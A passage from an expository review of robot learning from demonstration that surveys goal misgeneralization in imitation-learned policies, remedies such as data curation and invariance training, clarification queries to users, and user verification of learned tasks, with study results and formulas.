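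A robot can also fail at the skill and pursue the wrong goal in the same attempt. After further practice, Kshitiz and colleagues' robot knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of the 20 trials in which it was supposed to pack the soap. In six of those trials it went on to pack some gum, which the instruction had not mentioned.

The bookshelf robot in *CUPID* (2025), which Agia (2026) also describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, is harder to classify. It had to take out a particular book by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The two methods were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The researchers then tested the robot against a white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls. The robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing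 that book to fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts.

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six other cubes lay nearby. When they removed the other cubes, performance dropped drastically. The robot had clearly come to depend on its surroundings, but removing the cubes could not show whether it would have followed them to a new position.

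| Case | What changed | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon and coke | The instruction | Goal misgeneralization, if the models could have done the spoon task there |
| Two camera views | The pairing of view and instruction | Goal misgeneralization |
| New instructions in LIBERO scenes | The instruction | Goal misgeneralization for π0.5, less certain for OpenVLA-OFT |
| Swapped objects | The object's position | Goal misgeneralization, toward a place |
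| Yak and chips | The instruction | Goal misgeneralization |
| Bookshelf | The pairing of background and method | Right book, wrong method; a wrong goal only if keeping the other book in place is part of the task |
| Cube transfer | The surrounding cubes | Capability failure caused by causal confusion |

### After only a few demonstrations

Most of these cases come from large datasets or dozens of demonstrations, usually given by researchers or trained operators. The bookshelf robot, for example, learned from at least 120. Clear cases involving a lay user and only a few demonstrations are much harder to find.

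The closest example is in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), where a person teaches a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the robot may learn to go to a position beside the bowl. When the researchers tried existing methods on this task, the robot could focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone. *CIVIL* proposes that users put markers on the relevant objects and say what they are paying attention to. In its user study, robots taught this way performed better for the same teaching time. This suggests that the users' ordinary demonstrations had left out something important, but a robot that performs worse has not necessarily learned a different goal.

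There are still reasons to expect the problem in homes. Suppose a user gives five demonstrations, and the right action depends on a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a book lies on top of another. An irrelevant yes-or-no detail that varies at random, such as whether a lamp is on, has a 1 in 16 chance of matching that condition in all five demonstrations or being its opposite in all five. With 20 such details, the chance that at least one does this is about 72%. With 50 demonstrations, that chance is practically zero. A camera image contains far more than 20 details, so even a user who varies the scene will probably leave some spurious correlations.

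Langosco and colleagues point out that a program must train in varied enough conditions to be competent in a new scene. A robot trained from scratch on five demonstrations will therefore more often be clumsy than skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The worrying case is a pretrained model that already has the skills but must infer from a few demonstrations what to do with them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues give an example of this combination from outside robotics. They showed a large language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6", in which the model had to ask for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The examples were all correct, but they also fitted the rule "always ask a question first".

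### Whether a copied policy has a goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues define goals through behaviour. They count a program's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the program does well at achieving that goal, whatever is happening inside it. By this definition, a policy trained to copy movements can have the wrong goal even if nothing inside it represents a goal.

Langosco and colleagues make the idea more precise by comparing two explanations of a movement $\tau$. Either the program is pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a "device" $d$ following a fixed rule:

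$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability given to each reward or device beforehand. The program's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if it scores badly on the intended reward in the new scene but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers could calculate this in a small grid world, but doing so for a robot arm would be very hard. Even if a robot seems to be pursuing a goal, several goals may fit its behaviour. The program in the coin game might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end, and further experiments favoured the first explanation.

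Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction affects π0.5's movements along two paths, which can steer the arm to different places. One path runs through the part of the network that processes the image, and the other is direct. The researchers blocked each path in turn in 200 attempts with a moved object. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the object 29 times. Blocking the path through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct path raised it to 64. The path through the image was therefore steering the arm toward the object, and the direct path was steering it toward the object's old place. In the original scenes, both paths steered the arm to the same place, so blocking the direct path made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object 199 times out of 200. The robot usually behaves as if its goal were the old place, but when the object has moved,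 only the direct path steers it there.

A sceptic might say that the term "poor generalization" already covers these failures. Xing and colleagues describe shortcut learning, Fang and colleagues describe counterfactual failures, and neither group needs a notion of goals to explain its results. A copied policy also has no separate parts for skill and purpose that an engineer could fix independently.

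But the two kinds of failure may need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a system plans toward a biased goal, making it better at predicting the effects of its actions could make matters worse, because it would pursue that goal more effectively. Something similar may have happened with a copied policy when Kshitiz and colleagues let a robot trained on ordinary demonstrations practise further by learning from its own successes. Its average progress through the packing task rose from 45% to 68%, but it still completed only 20% of the tasks and still packed things nobody had asked for. These figures come from just 20 trials at each stage, so they are only suggestive.

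The label seems worth keeping for household robots, as long as it describes only their behaviour and not what is inside the machine. A clumsy robot needs more practice, but one that has learned a different goal needs more information about what the user meant. The second failure is also easier to miss, because the robot seems to work properly until someone notices which item is in the box.

### Remedies that need no user

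The most direct remedy is to break the spurious correlation in the training data. In the coin game, the program did far better at getting the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place.

More variety does not always help. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view. A model's success with new pairings of task and view fell to zero, because each view now identified a single task. Designers therefore need to vary the irrelevant factors independently of the task.

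Kshitiz and colleagues varied the demonstrations by having a second person interfere. While an operator controlled the robot, this person took out packed items, turned objects round or blocked the space meant for the next one, and the operator had to carry on from there. A robot trained on these demonstrations packed the wrong item in 3 of 20 trials. It completed 60% of the real packing tasks, compared with 20% for the robot trained on ordinary demonstrations.

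Augmentation creates the missing variety by editing existing recordings. Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each of their two objects from the other camera's view. This raised the success rate with swapped views from 20% to 55%, compared with 75% when they recorded a third object from both views. Swapping objects between images also made the robots less likely to do the wrong task.

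Data curation removes harmful demonstrations instead of adding new ones. The method in *CUPID* runs the trained robot several times and gives each demonstration $\xi$ a score:

$$\text{score}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,E_i(\xi)$$

There are $m$ test runs, and $R_i$ is the result of run $i$. $E_i(\xi)$ estimates the demonstration's influence on that run, which is how much training on the demonstration encouraged the actions the robot took, averaged over the moments of the run. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, a demonstration with an influence of 0.5 on a successful run and 2 on a failed one scores $(0.5-2)/2=-0.75$, so it is a good candidate for removal.

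Using 25 test runs of the bookshelf robot, this method singled out demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. Removing half the demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%. A method that favours consistent demonstrations hardly helped, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent than the others.

A lay user would find it hard to benefit from curation. Someone has to judge the test runs, which must include scenes where following the misleading cue leads to the wrong action. The data must also contain counterexamples. If every demonstration with a white background had been a horizontal pull, removing demonstrations could not have shown the robot what else to do there. And if a user gives only five demonstrations, keeping half of them leaves the robot little to learn from.

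Invariance training teaches a network to represent a scene the same way when only irrelevant factors change. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) alter the viewpoint, the look of the surroundings or the image quality in recordings of robot movements. They then train one network to represent the original and altered versions similarly, and train the robot's policy to predict the network's representation of what comes next.

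They tested the method in simulation on two groups of tasks. The robot had seen each group from only one viewpoint, which was different for each group. When the viewpoints were swapped, an ordinary policy never did the right task and often did one from the other group. The new method succeeded in 58% of attempts and rarely did a task from the wrong group. In a broader test with changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, its success rate averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. It did better than OpenVLA-OFT in the camera and noise tests but worse when the lighting or background changed. OpenVLA-OFT also did better when nothing was changed, with a success rate of 95.3% compared with 81.6%.

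Researchers can also correct a trained model while it runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate how each of the two paths in π0.5 changes the next movement, then strengthen the effect that comes through the image and subtract the direct one. On a benchmark where objects had been moved, this raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

Augmentation and invariance training both depend on someone deciding in advance what is irrelevant. A manufacturer can safely assume that no owner wants the camera angle to determine which object the robot picks up, but colour may matter, as it does to the owner of the red-handled knife. Dai and colleagues warn that training on images with altered colours can confuse a robot whose user cares about colour. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) therefore has the user say whether a visual detail matters before the software varies it.

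## Asking the user to clarify

A robot can ask the user which details matter instead of guessing. A clarification query is a request for information that would distinguish between the intentions the robot still considers possible. The answer can rule out tasks that are too broad, which another correct demonstration cannot do. Eight rules still fitted after the four passes with the coffee mug. If the robot asks "May I carry the mug over the laptop?" and the user says no, the robot can discard the four that allow this.

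Queries differ mainly in what the user has to do.

| Kind of query | Example from the coffee task | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The robot carries the mug along a route and asks "Was that right?" | Judges the outcome |
| Feature | "Does the distance from the laptop matter?" | Says whether one aspect matters, or which values are allowed |
| Comparison | The robot shows two routes and asks which is better | Picks one |
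| Correction | The robot moves towards its best guess and lets the user push it | Pushes the arm |
| Demonstration | "Show me again, starting from here." | Guides the arm through the task |

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) distinguishes a correction, which fixes part of a motion, from a demonstration, which covers the whole task. People correct robots without being asked, but a robot can also invite a correction as the answer to a query.

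### Which questions suit people

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) began *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* by studying the questions people ask when learning a task. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as dipping a block over a bin as if adding salt. They could then question the experimenter before and while doing the task. They asked about 41 questions each, and 82% of these were about features, such as whether it mattered how they held the block. Another 14% were requests for a judgement, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Most questions needed only a yes or no, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

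In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, three skills by moving its arm. Simon asked two label questions about pouring cereal, two feature questions about pouring soda, and two demonstration questions about salting a salad. Participants then picked the best kind of question on three criteria.

| Kind | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted easiest | Voted most informative | Voted smartest |
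|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14 s | 3 s | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Feature | 10 s | 7 s | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Demonstration | 7 s | 24 s | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Only the difference in smartness was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't establish that people find one kind of question easier or more informative, although a demonstration clearly takes longest to give. Each kind was also tested with only one skill and two scripted questions, so some of the differences may come from those questions. The average answer time for feature questions includes five people who had trouble understanding Simon. Without them, the average was 4 seconds, close to the time for label questions.

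Cakmak and Thomaz recommend relying mainly on feature questions, but warn that these are the hardest for software to phrase in a way people understand. A robot can avoid some of this difficulty by acting out the feature. The robot Simon turned the bottle as it asked "Should I keep this orientation at the start?", so participants didn't have to interpret a rotation described in degrees about an axis.

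A particular advantage of label questions is that a robot can learn that a movement is allowed even if no user would ever demonstrate it. For example, one of Simon's cereal-pouring movements was valid, but no participant had demonstrated it, probably because the arm was awkward to move that way by hand.

### Choosing a question

A common way to choose a question is to calculate its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the user's intention. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

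$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the user's answer and $w$ is what the user wants. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unsure the robot is of the answer. The other term measures how unsure it would still be if it knew what the user wanted, averaged over the possible intentions. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give with confidence.

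Suppose two intentions are equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" under one and "no" under the other. Then $H(q)$ is 1 bit. If the user never makes a mistake, the other term is zero and the question yields the full bit. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, the gain is:

$$1-\big(-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\big)=1-0.47=0.53\text{ bits}$$

If the robot was already 90% sure of the intention, the same question to the same user would yield only 0.21 bits.

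Even an imperfect answer can be more informative than many demonstrations. After the 100 passes in the earlier example, the robot still had a 33% belief that the user cared about the laptop but wasn't paying attention. If the robot asks whether the laptop matters and the user says yes, this belief rises to 82%, even allowing for a 10% error rate in the answer.

When a robot asks a user to compare two options, it should consider whether the user can tell them apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. Under an older method, volume removal, the robot picks questions whose answers eliminate as many possibilities as they can, so it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical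 options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The same question scores zero under information gain, because the answer would be random whatever the user wanted.

The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 people using a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the software had learned from those questions. However, the researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, and a user at home might be less consistent.

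A designer can also subtract a penalty from each question's gain to reflect the user's time or effort, though someone has to choose how large the penalty should be. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop asking once the penalty for every remaining question exceeds its gain. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, for example, the robot would ask the question that yields 0.53 bits but not the one that yields 0.21.

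*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with the user's demonstrations and uses comparison questions to fine-tune what the robot inferred. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), the robot uses a rule to choose between asking about a preference and asking for a demonstration of a skill, and the rule also takes into account what an answer would reveal about later tasks. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) argues that the choice of which attribute to ask about should also depend on how people think. "The red one?" is probably quicker to answer than "The one 9 cm tall?", even if both would identify the cup equally well.

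Information gain does not account for how much a mistake would matter. If 2% of owners object to putting the red-handled knife in the dishwasher, asking about it yields at most 0.14 bits. If owners divide evenly over which side of the sink to stack the plates on, asking about that could yield a whole bit. Yet a wrong guess may ruin the knife, while stacking the plates on the wrong side does no damage. A household robot should probably choose questions by the harm an answer could prevent as well as the uncertainty it would remove.

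### When to ask

A robot has to recognize when it needs help. The method in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) detects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as when a laptop is somewhere it never was during teaching. Aleatoric uncertainty, as the paper uses the term, comes from conflicting demonstrations, such as when the user goes left around the laptop one time and right the next.

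One general way to tell whether a robot lacks data or the user was inconsistent is to train several networks on the same demonstrations. The networks tend to disagree in an unfamiliar scene, but where the user was inconsistent, they tend to agree that both actions are about equally likely. A robot that lacks data should request a demonstration in the unfamiliar scene. If the user was inconsistent, more demonstrations in the same scene may only repeat the conflict, so it would be better to ask whether both actions are acceptable.

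Celemin and Kober let the teacher correct the robot or rate its behaviour, and the robot also treats some behaviour as implicitly approved. With highly inconsistent teachers, their method learned faster than the alternatives they tested. They also report that, in a user study, the method's components improved the teaching experience and made better use of data.

Neither warning sign is certain to appear when consistent demonstrations fit several intentions. If a fruit bowl stood behind the coaster in every demonstration, all the networks might learn to follow the bowl. Their outputs would then agree, and the robot would carry on without asking.

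Franzese, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, address this problem by keeping an explicit list of candidate reference frames. Their system, LIRA, deals with each movement in the task as follows:

1. It keeps the frames in which the movement's end point varied least across the demonstrations. After a single demonstration, it keeps them all.
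2. It removes some frames using assumptions about handling objects. For example, if the next movement carries a cup, the current movement is probably aimed at the cup.
3. It works out where each remaining frame would send the gripper in the present scene, and groups the frames that lead to the same place.
4. If there is more than one group, it moves the gripper towards the largest group's goal and asks the user whether this is right.

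In the fruit bowl example, LIRA would ask nothing while the coaster and the bowl stayed together, because both frames lead to the same spot. If someone moved the coaster 30 cm, the frames would give different goals, and the robot would stop and ask the user. This spares the user questions whose answers wouldn't change what the robot does, but the user has to be nearby when the goals differ.

The user can reply to LIRA by saying "right" or "wrong", by pushing the gripper towards the correct goal, or by moving it all the way there. A push gives more information than "wrong" because it also rules out goals in the opposite direction. Moving the gripper to the goal gives the most information but takes the most effort.

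Franzese and colleagues tested the pushing version with 12 engineering students who had never taught a robot by hand. The task was to stack six numbered boxes into three pairs, and the researchers moved the boxes between rounds. A comparison system chose at random between equally plausible frames and needed a complete new demonstration after each mistake. With that system, participants succeeded after four demonstrations of about two minutes each. With LIRA, they gave one demonstration, followed by pushes of about a second each. Teaching took at most half as long, participants reported a lower workload, and the robot never stacked a box in the wrong place.

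The comparison system was a weak baseline, since few designers would have a robot guess at random. Still, replacing a two-minute demonstration with a one-second push saves a lot of time, and the participants needed no technical vocabulary to give the push.

### Learning from a push

In LIRA, a push selects a goal from a list, whereas Losey and colleagues use pushes to change the weights in a reward function while the robot is moving. The robot compares the features of its planned path with those of the path after the push, then adjusts the weights to favour the changes the person made. If someone presses the arm down as it carries a cup, the robot infers that the cup should stay low and replans the rest of the movement.

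The first experiment compared a robot that learns from physical corrections with one that uses impedance control, in which the arm yields to a push but then returns to its original plan. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. With the learning robot, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got better results. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but did not find it any more predictable.

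People correcting a robot rarely change only what they mean to change. Someone who presses a robot's arm down may also tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot could infer that the tilt was deliberate. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that the push changed most. In a study with 12 people, this worked better than updating every feature when the robot had the wrong weights for several features. When only the weight for height was wrong, the robot kept the cup closer to the correct angle but learned the height less accurately. Participants also knew which features the robot was tracking and how it would interpret their pushes, which most lay users would not know.

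### Naming what the demonstrations left out

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker et al., May 2026) describes a robot that looks for underspecified features, which may matter to the user but which the demonstrations reveal little about, and then asks for demonstrations that address them. The robot treats high variation between demonstrations as a warning sign, whether the user didn't care or wasn't paying attention.

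What counts as high differs between features. The researchers therefore simulate many demonstrators who either attend to a feature or ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then scores every possible set $U$ of underspecified features:

$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\propto P(U)\prod_{i\in U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{ignored})\prod_{i\notin U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{attended})$$

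Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$ across the demonstrations, and $P(U)$ is the probability of the set beforehand.

In the first three coffee passes, the mug's distance from the person varied far more than its distance from the laptop. Suppose the simulations show that the variance for the laptop is eight times as likely if the user was attending to the laptop, and the variance for the person is five times as likely if the user was ignoring the person. With equal priors, the four possible sets score as follows:

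| Underspecified features | Relative score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 1 = 8 | 15% |
| Laptop | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% |
| Person | 8 × 5 = 40 | 74% |
| Both | 1 × 5 = 5 | 9% |

The robot would therefore ask about the person. In the user study, the request was "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]", followed by an invitation to demonstrate the task again while focusing on that feature.

The robot gives each batch of demonstrations its own attention values, the $\beta_i$ in the earlier formula from *Robots That Know What to Ask*. It sets a low value for the person and high values for everything else in the original demonstrations, and does the reverse for the new ones. So if the user lets the mug tilt a little while concentrating on the person, the robot should largely disregard the tilt.

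Some features vary a lot because they are irrelevant. To avoid asking about every apple and fork on the table, the robot first has a language model, GPT-5.2, judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. This saves the user's time but prevents questions about unusual wishes. For example, a user who wanted the coffee kept away from the apple would probably never be asked about it.

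In simulation, Merker and colleagues started with ten demonstrations made without regard to one or two features, then added as many as five targeted ones. Asking about the features the robot had flagged generally worked better than asking about random features, including when four irrelevant objects were on the table. The benefit was smaller when the neglected feature was the mug's height, because attending to the other features often produced a good height anyway.

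The method would miss a habit such as always passing on the near side of the laptop, because such a habit has almost no variance. LIRA asks the user about some of these cases, where several objects explain the movement equally well, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Whether the explanations helped

The user study had 12 participants, with an average age of 28.5, who guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. Before each part, the researchers told them that the robot should learn to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from electronics and people. Participants taught the robot in three versions of the task. In the unguided version, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the explanation version, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave three demonstrations about the person and three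 about the laptop in every version, for a total of 216.

The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed starting set and measured how much the robot's behaviour improved. On a scale where 1 is the whole range between the worst and best available movements, the average changes were:

| Request | Change in reward | Workload out of 100 | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
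| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |

The explanation version did significantly better than the other two versions. Those two made the robot slightly worse than it had been with the starting set alone. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some participants liked being told what to focus on, while others found it easier to repair a movement they had just seen.

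However, the gain depended on the weighting. In the main comparison, only the explanation data had separate attention values. Without them, the explanation version scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three versions, the explanation version still scored best, but the differences were no longer significant.

Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't know what the user was attending to. Participants' own accounts support this. Those who had watched the robot often reported focusing on the wrong feature, while those who had heard an explanation overwhelmingly reported focusing on the right one. This is a good reason to name the feature, but it suggests that the main benefit came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. There is much less evidence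 that the demonstrations themselves improved.

The recordings support this. On average, participants kept the mug hardly any further from the named object than in the other versions, but their distances varied more. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two opposite ways. Some took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a cue to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others took it as a cue to stay as far away as possible. Participants also paid less attention to the other features, which helps explain why unweighted data made the robot worse.

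The study did not test the hardest parts of the method with people. The explanation always named the right feature, so the result doesn't account for the robot's mistakes about what was missing. Participants had been told that all four features mattered, so they had no chance to reply that they were indifferent. They also rated their experience of operating robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, which makes them more practised than many lay users.

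Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters and requesting demonstrations only if it does. This seems clearly better than always requesting demonstrations. In the experiment with Simon, asking and answering a feature question took about 17 seconds in total, while a single demonstration took 31. A user who doesn't care about the feature would also have nothing useful to demonstrate.

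### Changing one detail at a time

Some misleading cues are hard for a user to spot. A robot may fail to fetch a glass mug because it trained only on ceramic ones, but a user who sees it crash into the coffee table may blame the table. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot in which five people tried to identify the details behind a simulated robot's failures without help, and none did better than chance.

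One method shows the user a counterfactual, an altered version of the scene in which the robot would have behaved correctly. The user first demonstrates the right behaviour in the scene where the robot failed. The software then searches for the smallest change to the scene, such as a different colour or a missing object, that would make the robot's existing policy act almost as the user did. It shows the user the failure beside the altered version and asks whether the changed detail should matter.

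If the user says a detail shouldn't matter, the software makes many copies of the demonstration that vary that detail and trains the robot on them. Zewe (2023), in *A faster way to teach a robot*, gives the example of a user who demonstrates picking up a white mug. Once the user confirms that colour is irrelevant, the software can generate the same demonstration with thousands of differently coloured mugs. The owner of the red-handled knife would say that colour matters, so the software would not vary it.

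Peng and colleagues tested the questions with 20 people, only a tenth of whom had worked with machine learning. The participants gave 240 responses about failures in three simulated settings. They identified the cause significantly more often when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw only the robot's behaviour, and the difference was largest in the setting with the most objects and colours. When the altered detail mattered to the assigned goal, they correctly said so 79% of the time. In the other 21%, the robot could have learned to ignore something important.

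The method needs a list of the scene details that might matter and software that can edit them. The researchers also generated the counterfactuals from ideal demonstrations instead of the participants' own. A lay user's clumsy movement might match the robot's behaviour in the wrong altered scene, or in none.

### What asking costs

Asking questions can help a robot learn, but it also interrupts the teacher. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught the robot Simon to recognize arrangements of coloured paper shapes. Simon either asked nothing, asked after every example, asked only under certain conditions, or waited until the teacher invited questions. It learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it asked, and people preferred all three questioning versions to the one that asked nothing. However, *Active Learning with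 Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* draws on the same research to warn that constant questions make the interaction undesirable, and favours letting the teacher decide when to hear them.

Waiting for the user to invite questions seems sensible when the robot is unsure where to stack plates. It is riskier when the robot is unsure how to handle hot coffee, because a user who doesn't know that the robot is unsure has no reason to invite a question. Cakmak and Thomaz note that even when a robot does ask, people sometimes ignore the question, especially if they think it is a bad one.

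The wording can also lead people towards an answer. In the experiment where people asked the questions, they added "right?" when they strongly expected a yes. A robot could do the same to reveal what it believes, but a polite or distracted user might just agree with "I should keep the mug low, right?" LIRA's pushing version carries a similar risk because it takes silence as approval. If the user looks away for a moment, the robot eliminates every other candidate, possibly including the correct one. Lowering their probabilities instead would let the robot correct the mistake later.

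Some questions have no accurate short answer. One participant could not say yes or no when Simon asked about pouring soda from different heights, because "it depended". Another approved a way of pouring cereal but later explained that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should understand replies such as "sometimes". Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option to comparison questions, which reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

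A broader question can also waste time if the robot knows too little to choose sensible examples. In Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues' *Train your robot in AR*, people wearing augmented-reality glasses taught a virtual robot to use kitchen appliances. After seeing someone heat milk in a microwave, the robot asked whether a microwave could also heat cola. The answer helps define what the skill applies to, but few owners will have considered heating cola. Participants found the system engaging, yet few returned for further sessions.

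The most serious problem arises when the user's intention isn't on the robot's list. Information gain has the same limitation that Bobu and colleagues found in ordinary Bayesian updating, because it only measures how well a question separates the listed intentions. Suppose the user wants the mug kept away from a pot plant, but the robot has no feature for the plant. The robot shows the user two routes, and they choose the one further from the plant. If that route is also further from the laptop, the robot becomes more confident that the laptop matters.

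A robot is more likely to detect that its list of candidate goals is incomplete if the user can reject every option. Franzese and colleagues describe a robot that must put a cucumber in the middle of a box, halfway between two edges. In a larger box, a goal measured from either edge alone is wrong. If those were the only two candidates, the user could reject both, and the robot could infer that its list was incomplete. The researchers add goals that depend on pairs of frames, which for six objects means 15 more candidates and potentially many more questions. This works only because they thought of pairs in advance. To learn about the pot plant, the robot would have to ask an open question, such as "What else should I watch out for?", and be able to use the answer.

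## How users can check what the robot learned

A robot can ask sensible questions, get honest answers and still learn the wrong task, for instance because it never considered the task the user intended. The user will want to discover this before the mistake can hurt someone, such as when the robot carries hot coffee past a guest. In verification, the user checks whether the learned task matches the intended one in scenes nobody demonstrated.

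Seeing the robot succeed once is not enough to verify what it learned. If it carries the mug round the laptop to the coaster, the user knows what it does in that arrangement, but very little about what it will do when the laptop moves. Verification also differs from trust, the user's willingness to rely on the robot, because people can trust a robot that has learned the wrong task or distrust one that has learned the right one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, therefore aim for appropriate trust, meaning that people rely on the robot in situations it can handle and take control in the others.

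### Replays and previews

Users usually check a newly taught skill by having the robot replay it. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman and colleagues tested whether people teach better with more feedback than a replay. Their 48 participants, whose average age was 26, guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to set a table and to mix potting soil. For each job, they divided the work into skills, demonstrated each skill once, and combined the skills into recipes for whole tasks. They had up to 40 minutes per job.

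All participants could replay skills and recipes on the real arm, and a quarter of them had no other feedback. Another quarter also had an augmented-reality headset, which showed an animated robot performing the learned skill in the room. The headset could show one skill applied to up to four objects at once, so a user who had demonstrated scooping sand could see how the same movement would look at the lime and manure buckets.

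A third group got written feedback from GPT-4o instead. Before the participants demonstrated anything, GPT-4o compared their list of skills with its own and pointed out skills that were missing, redundant or too specific. It also commented on individual demonstrations, using a plot of the arm's path and images from the start and end of the demonstration. The last group had both the headset and the written feedback.

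The researchers then tested each robot on six tasks per job. Participants knew about two of these while teaching. Two others were new tasks in the same layout, such as adding a knife to a place setting, and the last two were the known tasks with the objects moved. The scores are the share of steps the robot completed, such as closing the gripper on a fork.

| Feedback | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Known tasks, new layout |
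|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Replay and augmented reality | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Replay and language model | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| All three | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

Across all tasks, the group with everything did significantly better than each of the others. The replay-only group's score fell from a third on known tasks to 6% once the objects had moved, a drop that users could not have predicted by replaying a skill in its original layout. Even the best group's robots completed fewer than half the steps in a new layout.

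The two kinds of feedback seem to complement each other. One participant who had both did not trust the language model's advice to split up actions, because it came without a reason, but added that "AR would prove to me why and it was fast". The comments on single demonstrations did not seem to help, but the only evidence for this is that people who used them more got no better results, as no group received only these comments. GPT-4o sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that were not there, and a newer model might do better.

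Moorman and colleagues also measured how well participants could predict their robot's performance, which is closer to verification. For each task, participants rated four statements, such as "The robot will succeed at accomplishing the task with the recipe I created". The researchers converted the ratings to a number between 0 and 1 and measured the gap between that number and the robot's actual score. On the held-out tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all three kinds of feedback than with replay only. On the known tasks, the groups did not differ significantly.

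This result is weaker than it looks, because the gap can shrink without anyone predicting better. If every participant had rated every task 0.7, the average scores imply a gap of about 0.51 with replay only and 0.14 with all three, because the second group's robots were better. An answer of "I don't know" also counted as 0, the same as a prediction of complete failure.

Participants with all three kinds of feedback spent longer teaching than those with replay only or with replay and the headset. Participants who used replay more had a higher workload and less trust, while those who used the other feedback more had more trust. Replay may not have caused the higher workload and lower trust, since people whose robots keep failing have more reason to use it.

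A preview can't replace a real run because it shows every grasp succeeding, even when a fork would slip out of the gripper. It is best for checking where the arm will go, which is also what changes most when someone moves the objects.

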